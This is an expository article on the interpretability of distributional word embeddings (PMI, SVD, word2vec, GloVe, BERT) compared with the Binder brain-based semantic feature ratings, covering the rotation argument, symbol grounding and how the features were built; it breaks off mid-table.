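# Interpretability of distributional word vectors compared with brain-based semantic features

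## What are distributional word vectors and feature-based word vectors?

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word, so that people can compare words by arithmetic. Distributional semantic models compute these numbers from text by tracking which words appear near which others. Feature-based vectors use human judgements instead, with people listing the properties of a thing or rating how strongly a word evokes colour, pain, movement and so on. Linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists use both kinds as models of word meaning, and distributional vectors are also one of the foundations of modern language technology.

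A person can read a feature-based vector directly because each of its numbers has a name, unlike the numbers in most distributional vectors. Researchers call this a difference in interpretability, and several have tried to reduce it by translating one kind of vector into the other.

### The distributional hypothesis

Distributional models rest on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi" (water spinach). Someone who doesn't know the word but reads about it sautéed with garlic, over rice and with salty leaves, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that it is a leafy green. In 1954, the linguist Zellig Harris described the relationship as a matter of degree, writing that the difference in meaning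 between two words corresponds "roughly to the amount of difference in their environments".

Boleda (2026) explains in *Distributional Semantics* that the distributional hypothesis holds that similar meanings lead to similar contexts, and that model builders infer similar meanings from similar contexts. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, also describe a stronger version, in which a word's contexts determine its meaning. Building a useful vector requires only the weaker version.

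### Counting, weighting and reducing

The traditional method starts with a corpus, which is a large body of text, and a context window, say four words on either side of a word. For every word in the vocabulary, a program counts how often each other word falls inside the window. These counts form a table with one row per word and one column per context word. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, the row for "cherry" has 442 under "pie" and 2 under "computer", while the row for "digital" has 5 under "pie" and 1,670 under "computer".

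Each row is already a word vector, though an unwieldy one. It has one dimension (coordinate) for each word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 in total, and most of the values are zero. The width of the window also affects which words have similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools when the window covers two words on either side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it covers five.

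Two words count as similar when their whole rows are similar, whether or not they ever occur together. In a toy table from Günther and colleagues, "physician" and "doctor" never occur together, but their counts with "patient", "hospital" and "medicine" are nearly proportional (4, 5 and 3 for "physician", 10, 10 and 7 for "doctor"). This lets the method detect synonyms, which writers seldom put side by side.

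Raw counts have a defect, which is that words like "the" occur near everything. The usual repair is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ ( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

Suppose a small corpus yields 1,000 word–context pairs. "Dog" is in 50 of them, "bark" in 20, and both in 10. The probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, so

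PMI(dog, bark) = log₂ ( 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.02) ) = log₂ 10 = 3.32

The two words occur together ten times as often as chance would predict. If "the" is in 200 pairs, 12 of them with "dog", its raw count with "dog" is higher than that of "bark", but its PMI is only log₂ (0.012 / 0.01), or 0.26.

PMI is negative when two words occur together less often than they would by chance. Jurafsky and Martin's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* explains why most people discard negative values. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, they would occur together by chance once in a trillion pairs, and only an enormous corpus could show that the true rate is lower. Positive PMI (PPMI) therefore replaces every negative value with zero. PMI also gives very rare words scores that are too high. A common correction raises the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before converting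 them to probabilities, which slightly increases the probabilities of rare context words and so lowers their scores.

The last step shortens the rows. "Car" and "automobile" have separate columns, so a word that often occurs near one and a word that often occurs near the other can look unrelated. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique from linear algebra, finds such overlaps. It rewrites the weighted table M as a product of three matrices,

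M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U has a row for each word, V has a row for each context word, and Σ holds a list of numbers, the singular values, in descending order of how much each contributes to the table. Keeping only the 300 largest gives the best approximation to M that 300 dimensions allow, and the first 300 columns of U then serve as the word vectors. (Some researchers multiply them by the singular values first.) Günther and colleagues credit this kind of reduction with large gains in performance. It has a price. Before it, a coordinate had a plain meaning, such as "strength of association with *pie*". Afterwards each coordinate is a weighted mixture of all the old columns.

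### Learning the vectors directly

A word embedding is a short, dense vector, typically with 50 to 1,000 dimensions and hardly any zeros. Since 2013, most embeddings have come from models that learn the numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to lower the model's error, without a separate step to reduce the number of dimensions.

The best-known method is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of the word2vec software, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out. It turns reading into a guessing task. Take the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam". The pair "apricot" and "jam" is a real one; "apricot" and a word drawn at random, say "Tolstoy", is a fake. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as target (w) and one for its role as context (c), and both start out random. The model's estimate that a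 pair is real is

P(real) = σ(c · w), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here c · w is the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The function σ squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. For each real pair the training program draws k random words and adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(c_real · w) + Σ log σ(−c_random · w)

where the sum runs over the k random words. In practice each adjustment pulls "apricot" a little closer to "jam" and pushes it away from "Tolstoy". After billions of adjustments the program throws away the guessing task and keeps the target vectors, sometimes adding the context vectors to them. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real pair suited small corpora, and 2 to 5 were enough for large ones. Their vectors also had a regularity that nobody had trained for: the vector for "Madrid", minus "Spain",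 plus "France", lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, goes back to the table of counts. Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning introduced it in 2014. If X is the number of times two words occur together, GloVe looks for vectors and two correction terms (one per word, to absorb its overall frequency) such that

w · c + b_w + b_c ≈ log X

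GloVe fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. It minimises the squared error over all word pairs that occur together, giving rare pairs less weight. Because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the difference between two word vectors reflects how much more likely one word is than the other to appear near a given context word.

Count-based and prediction-based methods are closely related. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, which is similar to what PPMI and SVD do explicitly.

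All of these embeddings are static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Mouse", for example, has one vector for both the animal and the computer device. Contextual models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a neural network that processes a whole passage at once. It is trained to predict a selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them hidden behind a placeholder, using the text on both sides. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer its vector takes in information from the other tokens. The last layer outputs a vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers for each token, so "mouse" has different vectors in "a mouse ran" and "a mouse broke".

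This makes BERT awkward to compare with a list of ratings that has one entry per word. To get a single vector for each word, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, sampled 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per word and averaged the resulting vectors. Large language models still contain something close to static embeddings. As Boleda notes, their bottom layer is a table with one vector per token, which is in effect the model's lexicon.

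### Two measures of agreement

To compare two word vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have larger counts and so longer vectors. With raw Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information", and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

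Spearman correlation compares two rankings, which makes it the natural choice when the model's numbers and people's ratings are on different scales. One ranks the items by each set of scores and checks how far the ranks agree. With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and values near 0 no consistent relation. SimLex-999, a standard test, has people's similarity scores for 999 pairs of words, among them "vanish"/"disappear" at 9.8, "belief"/"impression" at 5.95, "muscle"/"bone" at 3.65, "modest"/"flexible" at 0.98 and "hole"/"agreement" at 0.3. A model that put these five in the same order, except for swapping the second and third, would score 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

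Real scores on the full test are much lower. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports 0.338 for its new 300-dimensional vectors on SimLex-999, against 0.690 on MEN, which measures how related two words are. "Coffee" and "cup" are closely related but not similar, and co-occurrence captures relatedness more easily than similarity.

### Meaning as a list of features

The other tradition is older than any of these programs. Componential theories hold that the meaning of a word breaks down into parts. In linguistics the parts are usually symbols that a theorist picks in advance and marks as present or absent, so that "enter" becomes

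[+MOVE, +PATH, −CAUSE, …]

A representation like this explains why words are similar. For example, "violinist" is similar to "athlete" because both have the feature HUMAN. But the choice of features depends on the theorist's intuition, and plus and minus signs cannot express degrees. The features are also coarse. Chersoni and colleagues point out that the usual ones do not distinguish "painter" from "violinist".

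Psychologists prefer to ask people. In a production norm study, participants see a word and write down properties of the thing it names, and the researchers count how many people gave each property. Ken McRae and colleagues published the best-known English set in 2005, covering 541 concepts. Part of its entry for "car" reads:

| Feature | People who listed it |
|---|---|
| has 4 wheels | 18 |
| is expensive | 11 |
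| a vehicle | 9 |
| is fast | 9 |

Researchers treat the counts as a measure of how salient a property is, not how true it is. Every car is a vehicle, for example, but twice as many people wrote that a car has wheels as wrote that it is a vehicle. A property that nobody writes down gets no count. Most norms of this kind cover hundreds of words, mainly concrete nouns, but Erin Buchanan, K. D. Valentine and Nicholas Maxwell released an English database of 4,436 concepts in 2019.

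Ratings avoid the problem of unmentioned properties because the researcher fixes the list of features and asks about every one. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues found that the emotional side of word meaning varied mainly along three scales, which were how pleasant a word is, how intense it is, and how much control it suggests. In one such set of ratings, "heartbreak" scores 2.5 for pleasantness, 5.7 for intensity and 3.6 for control. Osgood proposed treating these three numbers as a point in space, which was the first use of vectors for word meaning. The geometry of distributional models therefore comes from a system in which every axis had a name.

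In 2016, Jeffrey Binder and colleagues extended ratings beyond emotion. They chose 65 features of experience, from Colour and Pain to Time and Fearful, based on neuroscience research on how the brain processes each kind of information. People then rated 535 words on each feature from 0 to 6. A word's ratings on these Binder features are the main example of a brain-based vector.

### The two kinds side by side

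The table shows seven numbers from an embedding of "ketchup" beside seven from a rated vector for "dog". The values for "dog" come from the Binder data. The web page *Word embedding demo* lists all 50 numbers for "ketchup", and an embedding of "dog" would be the same kind of list.

| Embedding ("ketchup") | Value | Binder ratings ("dog") | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.19 | Vision | 5.35 |
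| Dimension 2 | −0.03 | Bright | 1.10 |
| Dimension 3 | −0.36 | Cognition | 0.35 |
| Dimension 4 | 0.26 | Benefit | 3.58 |
| Dimension 5 | 0.15 | Harm | 2.81 |
| Dimension 6 | 0.05 | Pleasant | 3.94 |
| Dimension 7 | 0.04 | Unpleasant | 0.71 |

Anyone can interpret the feature values on the right. They describe a dog as something people see, mostly pleasant, fairly useful and capable of doing harm. "Love" is nearly the opposite on two of these features, with 0.79 for Vision and 4.52 for Cognition. On the left, the value of 0.19 on dimension 1 can't be interpreted by itself, but whole embeddings can be compared. In a set that Boleda plots, "ketchup" is closer to "mustard" and "mayonnaise" than to "jam" or "syrup". This roughly matches what the words mean, but no single coordinate accounts for it.

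Embeddings, however, require no human ratings. Carlson and colleagues trained theirs on 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire and got vectors for 1,291,146 word forms. The Binder set required 34,775 average ratings (535 words times 65 features), each drawn from several people's answers. Embeddings are also easier to extend to new words. The 2014 GloVe vectors had no entry for "covid", but retraining on newer text added one, along with more than 700,000 other new words. Adding "covid" to the Binder set would require a new group of raters to answer 65 questions each.

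## What does it mean to call a word vector interpretable?

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least five different properties, and a word vector can have some of them without the others. *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (Balogh, Berend and colleagues) calls interpretability "a many-faceted notion which is hard to formalize".

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
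| A dimension is labelled | Someone fixed its meaning before giving any word a value on it |
| A dimension is coherent | The words that score highest on it share something people can recognise |
| A feature is decodable | A trained mapping can predict the feature from the vector |
| A feature is used | Changing how the vector encodes the feature changes what the model does |
| A feature is grounded | The feature concerns perception, action, emotion or other experience, and not only other words |

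### How the five properties come apart

In a table of word counts, the column for "the" is labelled, since everyone knows what it counts, but the words with the highest counts in it have little in common except that they are frequent.

Topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics, produce dimensions that are named only afterwards. Günther and colleagues describe one whose top words are "play", "stage", "audience", "theater" and "actors". The dimension is coherent, but a person has to see the list before naming it "drama", and critics have questioned how objective such names are. Balogh and colleagues automated the naming. They converted GloVe embeddings into 1,000-dimensional vectors with mostly zero values, then searched ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as that lemons are sour, for the concept most strongly associated with the words active on each dimension.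 They left dimensions with no positive association unnamed. A name found this way is a hypothesis that may be wrong, whereas the column for "pie" counts occurrences near "pie" by construction.

A feature can be decoded from a word's vector even when no dimension is labelled or coherent. Günther and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens trained a classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the thing it names has a property such as "is dangerous". The classifier can combine all the dimensions, so no single one has to stand for danger.

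Chersoni and colleagues caution that such tests give only indirect evidence of what a vector contains. For example, vectors might have two coordinates, one that separates animals from everything else and one that tracks pleasantness. A program that sorts words into animals and non-animals needs only the animal coordinate. Pleasantness can be decoded perfectly from these vectors, yet setting every pleasantness value to zero would not change the program's output. A program can also use a feature that a given mapping fails to decode. It might respond whenever two coordinates have the same sign, a property that no linear mapping can predict.

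Grounding, or a link to perception, is separate from having a clear label. In 2014 Elia Bruni and colleagues computed vectors of visual features directly from images and merged them with text-based vectors. A number computed from pixels is linked to perception even if nobody can name the visual pattern it measures. A count of how often "alligator" appears near "swamp" has a clear label but comes only from text.

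### The rotation argument

The usual case against reading the single dimensions of an embedding is mathematical. Skip-gram's objective, the quantity that training increases, contains the target vectors w and the context vectors c only inside dot products, c · w. Now rotate all the vectors together about the origin. In matrix form, this multiplies each vector by a matrix R for which RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Then

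(Rc) · (Rw) = cᵀRᵀRw = cᵀw = c · w

Rotating the vectors doesn't change any dot product or the objective. The rotated vectors therefore fit the text exactly as well as the original ones, however much text is used.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. Two word vectors have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, and both are rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise.

| | Before | After |
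|---|---|---|
| Word A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Word B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) |
| Cosine of A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose someone saw that B scored 0.8 on the second coordinate and A scored 0, and concluded that this coordinate measured sourness. After the rotation, A scores 0.71 on it, although the words, the text and the similarity between the words have not changed. The conclusion therefore had no basis in the objective.

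Training starts from random numbers, so the whole space is oriented differently on each run, and coordinate 17 in one run has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the next. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how much embeddings vary between runs, notes that all earlier work on this variation compared quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as cosines.

Rotation is only part of the freedom. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that the objectives of word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis (LSA, which applies SVD to a table of words and documents) depend on the word matrix V and the context matrix U only through their product. For any invertible matrix C,

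(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV

This allows stretching as well as turning. In the example above, doubling the second coordinate of every word vector and halving that of every context vector leaves all the dot products between words and contexts unchanged, so the fit to the text is unchanged too. But B becomes (0.6, 1.6), and its cosine with A falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve the cosines between words. Carrington and colleagues count d(d + 1)/2 − 1 degrees of freedom that alter cosines without altering the fit, where d is the number of dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, that is 45,149. They suggest that some of one embedding's apparent advantage over another on similarity tests may come from which of these equally good solutions the training happened to reach.

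*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) measures the distance between two embeddings using only the co-occurrence probabilities they predict, so the distance is zero when an invertible transformation turns one into the other.

### Limits of the argument

SVD removes arbitrary rotation, but that is not the only obstacle to interpretability. SVD axes are at right angles and ordered by descending singular value. Carrington and colleagues prove that conditions of this kind, together with a rule for choosing signs, leave a single solution.

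SVD dimensions are hard to interpret. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, give the example of "pear" in a model built from a large collection of web text. Its nearest neighbours are "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon", all of them fruits. But on the dimension where "pear" has its largest weight, the words at both ends are unrelated to fruit. The words with the strongest positive values are "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and those at the negative end include "sound", "need", "species" and "award".

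SVD picks the axes that account for the most variation in the whole table, which is a different aim from grouping related words. It also has to describe tens of thousands of words with a few hundred dimensions, so each dimension is active for words of every type. Murphy and colleagues contrast this with the way people describe things. A typical concrete concept in the production norms has about 10 to 20 properties, and people leave out properties that are obviously absent, such as a dog having no wheels.

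The rotation argument shows that the axes of a skip-gram space are arbitrary, but a feature may still lie along some other direction. If sourness is the second coordinate in the example, A scores 0 and B scores 0.8, which are the dot products of their vectors with the direction (0, 1). After the rotation, that direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and its dot products with the rotated vectors are still 0 and 0.8. Rotation can destroy the coherence of individual dimensions, but if a linear mapping can predict a feature from an embedding, an equally accurate linear mapping exists for every rotated or stretched version of that embedding.

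Günther and colleagues report that in 2016 Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to a word2vec space. They matched components to concreteness and to the emotional scales that Osgood proposed in 1957. Others have rotated LSA spaces to make the axes easier to read. Researchers also use sparse methods for this purpose, which set most values to zero. They check the result with a word intrusion test, in which people try to pick out the word that doesn't belong among a dimension's top words.

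### Labelled vectors made from text

The oldest distributional vectors have a label on every dimension. In a table of raw counts, that label is a context word. The rotation argument does not apply to these vectors, because rotating the table would replace the counts with mixtures that are no longer counts of anything.

A label of this sort shows where a number came from, but it may reveal little about the thing the word names. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, gives the example of "knife". He split ten million words of high-school reading into sections of about 150 words and compared words by the sections they occurred in. Each column of such a table has a clear label, the section of text it stands for. The neighbours of "knife" included "cut", "blade" and "spoon", but also "noni" and "nimuk", the names of two characters, a boy and a dog, from a story in which a knife is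 important. When he instead counted the two words on either side, the neighbours included "hammer", "shovel", "spoon" and "pencil". Every column in both tables has a label, but a person still has to work out why a given count is high.

A harder case comes from neuroscience. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, represented each noun by how often it occurs near 25 verbs in a corpus of a trillion words:

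see, hear, listen, taste, smell, eat, touch, rub, lift, manipulate, run, push, fill, move, ride, say, fear, open, approach, near, enter, drive, wear, break, clean

They chose the verbs by hand to cover basic sensory and motor activities, actions on objects and changes of position. For each verb they added up the counts for three forms, such as "taste", "tastes" and "tasted". They left out "saw" because it was also one of the nouns in the experiment. They then scaled each noun's vector of 25 numbers to length 1. "Celery" has a value of 0.84 for "eat", so this verb accounts for about 70% of the vector's squared length.

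Nine people looked at 60 nouns with pictures while a scanner recorded their brain activity by functional MRI. The model predicted the activity at each point v in the brain as a weighted sum,

y_v = Σ c_vi f_i(w)

where f_i(w) is noun w's value for verb i, and c_vi is a learned weight for how strongly that verb's value affects activity at v. Mitchell and colleagues trained the model on 58 nouns at a time, then had it match the two remaining nouns to their two brain images. It was right 77% of the time on average, against 50% by chance, and 62% of the time when both nouns came from the same category, such as two vegetables.

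The weights could also be inspected. The weights for "eat" predicted strong activity in a region that other researchers had linked to taste, those for "push" in a region linked to planning movements, and those for "run" in a region linked to seeing living things move. Raising a noun's value for "eat" changes the predicted image by a known amount at every point, so the labeled features directly affect the model's predictions.

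These vectors are therefore distributional and labelled with the names of experiences, but their values still measure text. The 0.84 for "celery" reflects how often writers put "celery" near forms of "eat", relative to the other 24 verbs, and nobody judged how edible celery is. The counts also include uses such as "run" for companies and "fear" for inflation. For a Binder rating, people answer a direct question about experience, such as how far they think of a football as having a characteristic colour.

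### The view that only relative position matters

Some theorists think it is a mistake to look for meaning in single dimensions. On what Chersoni and colleagues call the holistic view, a word's content lies entirely in its position relative to other words. They attribute this view to Sahlgren and Thomas Landauer, one of the creators of LSA, among others. Michael Jones and Douglas Mewhort wrote in 2007 that, unlike the feature "has wings", which has a birdlike meaning by itself, a coordinate in an LSA vector has no meaning apart from the rest of the pattern.

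Sahlgren traces the idea to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who compared language to chess. A bishop is a bishop because it moves differently from the other pieces, whatever it is made of. Saussure made the same point about the French word "mouton" and the English word "sheep". Both can refer to the same animal, but they have different places in their languages because only English has a separate word for the meat, "mutton". Zellig Harris similarly claimed that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution. Sahlgren concludes that distributional models capture "the meanings that are in the text", not those in people's heads or out in the world.

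The rotation argument supports only part of this holistic view. The skip-gram objective leaves the direction of the axes open, just as a table of distances between cities fixes the shape of a map but not which way is north. But count vectors have fixed, labelled axes, and even in a rotated space some directions correspond to recognisable features. Relative positions are not fully determined either, since in Carrington and colleagues' example, stretching the space changes the cosines between words without changing how well the model fits.

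Position also shows only how similar two words are, not in what respect. "Good" and "bad" both occur before "news", so a distributional model places them close together, much as it would two synonyms. Sahlgren accepts that the models do not separate these relations, but he replies that broad similarity is psychologically real, since people judge it quickly, with high agreement and without asking what "similarity" means. That is a reason to model similarity, but a person who wants to know why two words are close still needs features or some other explanation.

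### The grounding objection

Another criticism is that vectors made from text lack any connection to the things words refer to. It goes back to 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how symbols could mean anything to the system that manipulates them, and not only to the people who interpret its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, never to a meaning. Nobody could learn a first language this way, though a person who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as code-breakers do with ancient scripts.

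Harnad's proposed solution starts with perception. To tell horses apart, a person needs internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. To recognise something as a horse, the person also needs learned detectors for the features that distinguish horses from other things. The word "horse" gets its meaning by naming what those detectors pick out, and descriptions built from words grounded in this way can then explain other words.

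*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the objection directly to language data, stating that "like symbols, text is ungrounded". Extending the objection from symbols to vectors needs some defence, however. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs combine arbitrary tokens according to explicit rules. Harnad held that neural networks are not symbol systems, and he proposed using them to learn the feature detectors. Embeddings are not arbitrary tokens either, since similar words get similar vectors.

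The grounding objection can still apply to the model's input. If someone replaced each distinct word in the training corpus with its own code number, skip-gram would produce the same vectors from the same random start, because it treats words as unanalysed units. The training process doesn't depend on what alligators look like or whether they exist. Fernandino and Conant (2023), in *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, write that researchers now generally recognise that a purely distributional system has the same grounding problem as a symbolic one.

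*Predicting Neural Activity Patterns Associated with Sentences* (Anderson, Binder and colleagues, 2016) makes a related but more practical complaint. Its example is "alligator", whose vector partly records that the word often occurs near "swamp". The paper argues that such a vector contains "no specific information about the qualities or experienced features of the concept itself", so even when it predicts brain activity, it may not explain how the brain represents an alligator. The paper allows that the brain may keep track of linguistic context, but proposes that the brain activity such models predict also has substantial content from experience, which 65 named attributes, the Binder features, could describe more directly.

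### Replies to the objection

Günther and colleagues reviewed how the 1,000 most cited articles that cite the original LSA paper describe distributional models, then answered the complaints that these models have uninterpretable dimensions and ignore experience. They agree that calling the dimensions uninterpretable is "completely accurate" for LSA, word2vec and many other models. They object to extending the claim to all distributional models, because topic models are an exception and researchers can extract readable information from the others.

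The distributional hypothesis concerns the contexts in which words occur, and those contexts need not be linguistic. Researchers usually train on text because it is plentiful and already divided into words. Landauer and Dumais suggested in 1997 that adding pictures with and without rabbits as extra columns would let latent semantic analysis learn that "rabbit" and "hare" go with the rabbit pictures. Later researchers built models that combine text with images, sounds and even data on smells, and several of these predict human similarity ratings better than text-only models do. This is a good answer to the claim that the method itself excludes experience, but it does not ground an embedding trained only on text.

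The psychologist Max Louwerse offers the reply that does concern text-only models. Under his symbol interdependency hypothesis, language reflects the world people use it to describe, so patterns among words carry information about perception and action. Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan tested this in 2009 by arranging cities on a plane according to the similarities between the vectors for their names. The positions correlated with the cities' real locations. Related studies recovered the order of the days of the week, whether things are typically high up or low down, and which sense people mainly use to perceive something. Günther and colleagues say that language matches the world imperfectly and that text-based models tend to give too little weight to basic perceptual information.

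These findings count against Anderson and colleagues' statement if it means that information about experience cannot be recovered from co-occurrence, but they do not answer Harnad's argument. Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the same correlation for the fictional cities of Middle-earth. The map could be recovered because Tolkien's text contains enough information about it, which could also explain the result for real cities. Location is decodable from the vectors, but that does not make it grounded.

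Fernandino and Conant describe a compromise that several researchers have proposed, in which some words would get their meaning directly from experience and others indirectly, by occurring with words that already have meaning. Co-occurrence would then supply only part of meaning. The proposal resembles Harnad's own account of how descriptions extend a grounded vocabulary.

Feature-based vectors also have difficulty meeting Harnad's standard. *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (2016), which introduced the Binder features, criticises the verbal features of older theories because they are complex concepts themselves. For example, "has wings" is only informative to someone who knows what wings are. The Binder features avoid much of this problem by referring to kinds of experience, such as colour and pain, but the ratings are still numbers that people gave in answer to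 written questions. The Vision rating of 5.35 for "dog" summarises the judgements of people who have seen dogs, and it is connected to sight through their experience. A computer that stored the rating would have a label for a visual feature without being able to see.

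## How are brain-based feature vectors built, and how much can be read from them?

Binder and colleagues devised their 65 features because the properties in production norms, such as "has wings", are themselves complex concepts. Their 2016 paper, *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, explains that wings have their own properties, which have further properties in turn. The same is true of flying, barking and any other listed action, so a theory that starts from such properties never reaches a basic set.

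Such properties also have no known relationship to the brain, which has no system specifically for feathers or beaks. Even if single cells respond to single concepts, as some theorists have proposed, a list of those cells would not explain why a concept activates one group of cells and not another, or how a person learned the concept. Binder and colleagues therefore based their features on the kinds of information that different brain systems process.

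### Choosing the features

Other researchers had already collected ratings for kinds of experience, mostly for objects and a few senses. In 2013, Paul Hoffman and Matthew Lambon Ralph had people rate 160 nouns for colour, shape, motion, sound, touch, taste, smell and action. These ratings were better than production norms at predicting how quickly people process words.

Sebastian Crutch and colleagues extended the method to abstract words in 2012. Their participants rated 200 abstract and 200 concrete nouns for how closely they relate to time, space, quantity, emotion, polarity (positive or negative), social interaction, morality and thought, as well as to sensation and action. The team then tested how well a patient with severe aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, understood abstract nouns when the wrong answers varied in how close their meaning was to the right one. Similarity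 between the rated vectors predicted the patient's performance, while similarity between LSA vectors did not, though this evidence comes from only one person. In 2014 Joshua Troche, Crutch and Jamie Reilly found that three underlying factors (perceptual salience, emotional association and magnitude) accounted for 81% of the variance in these ratings. Abstract nouns scored higher than concrete ones on emotion, polarity, social interaction, morality and, less expectedly, space.

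Binder and colleagues wanted a single list of features that would work for objects, events and abstractions, and they chose the features using two rules. A feature could describe any aspect of mental experience, including having an idea or feeling afraid as well as seeing a colour. The brain also had to be likely to have a distinguishable system for that kind of experience, at a scale that brain imaging can detect, though the system need not be self-contained or confined to one place.

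The rule about brain systems explains why the list has only one feature for colour. Cells that prefer a particular colour cluster at a scale of 50 to 100 micrometres, which is too fine for a scanner to resolve. "Lemon" and "coffee" should therefore get similar scores on Colour, since each has a typical colour, even though the colours differ. By contrast, the motion of living things has a separate feature from other movement because a different brain region processes it.

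The evidence for these systems is strong for faces, colour and biological motion, but weaker for some other features. The paper describes the neural correlates of events' durations and typical times as "not yet clear". It also reports that the evidence does not support matching emotions such as anger and fear each to its own brain region, although overlapping networks remain possible. The term "brain-based" therefore fits Face better than it fits Time or Angry.

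The 65 features fall into 14 domains:

| Domain | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 15 | Vision, Colour, Pattern, Shape, Complexity, Bright, Dark, Large, Small, Motion, Biomotion, Fast, Slow, Face, Body |
| Somatic | 5 | Touch, Texture, Temperature, Weight, Pain |
| Audition | 7 | Audition, Sound, Loud, High, Low, Speech, Music |
| Gustation | 1 | Taste |
| Olfaction | 1 | Smell |
| Motor | 4 | Head, Upper Limb, Lower Limb, Practice |
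| Spatial | 7 | Landmark, Scene, Path, Near, Toward, Away, Number |
| Temporal | 4 | Time, Duration, Short, Long |
| Causal | 2 | Caused, Consequential |
| Social | 4 | Social, Communication, Human, Self |
| Cognition | 1 | Cognition |
| Emotion | 10 | Happy, Sad, Angry, Fearful, Disgusted, Surprised, Pleasant, Unpleasant, Benefit, Harm |
| Drive | 2 | Drive, Needs |
| Attention | 2 | Attention, Arousal |

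### The questions and the raters

The word list has 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. A research programme funded by the US intelligence community supplied 242 of these words, most of them concrete. Binder and colleagues added 293 nouns to include abstract words such as "etiquette" and to allow richer comparisons between categories. The verbs are mostly concrete, with 52 of the 62 naming physical or social actions.

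Every question about a noun began "To what degree do you think of this thing as" and ended with wording specific to the feature. The ending for Colour was "having a characteristic or defining color", and for Fearful "being someone or something that makes you feel afraid". Temperature, Texture and Weight each had two questions (for Temperature, one about hot and one about cold), and the higher average became the score. A high Temperature score therefore means that temperature matters to the concept, whether the thing is hot or cold.

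The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In each session, one worker read a sentence that fixed a word's part of speech and sense, then answered all the questions about that word. Each screen gave an example of a word that would score high on the feature and one that might score in the middle. The answers ran from 0 ("Not At All") to 6 ("Very Much"), with a separate button for "Not Applicable".

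In total, 1,743 people completed 16,373 sessions. To screen out careless answers, the researchers correlated each person's ratings for a word with the group's average ratings for it, and rejected the roughly 7% of sessions where the correlation was below 0.5. The remaining sessions, about 29 per word, had a mean correlation of 0.785.

This is good agreement, but it is measured across all of a word's features together. People's ratings of a shoe can correlate well because they agree that it is easy to see and does not talk, even if they disagree about how pleasant it is. The correlation therefore does not show how reliable each of the 65 features is. The screening also raised the correlation by removing the people who agreed least.

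### Reading "dog" and "love"

Chersoni and colleagues give these values for the two words on seven of the features, rounded here to two decimals. The last column is the product of the two values.

| Feature | "dog" | "love" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 5.35 | 0.79 | 4.2 |
| Bright | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Cognition | 0.35 | 4.52 | 1.6 |
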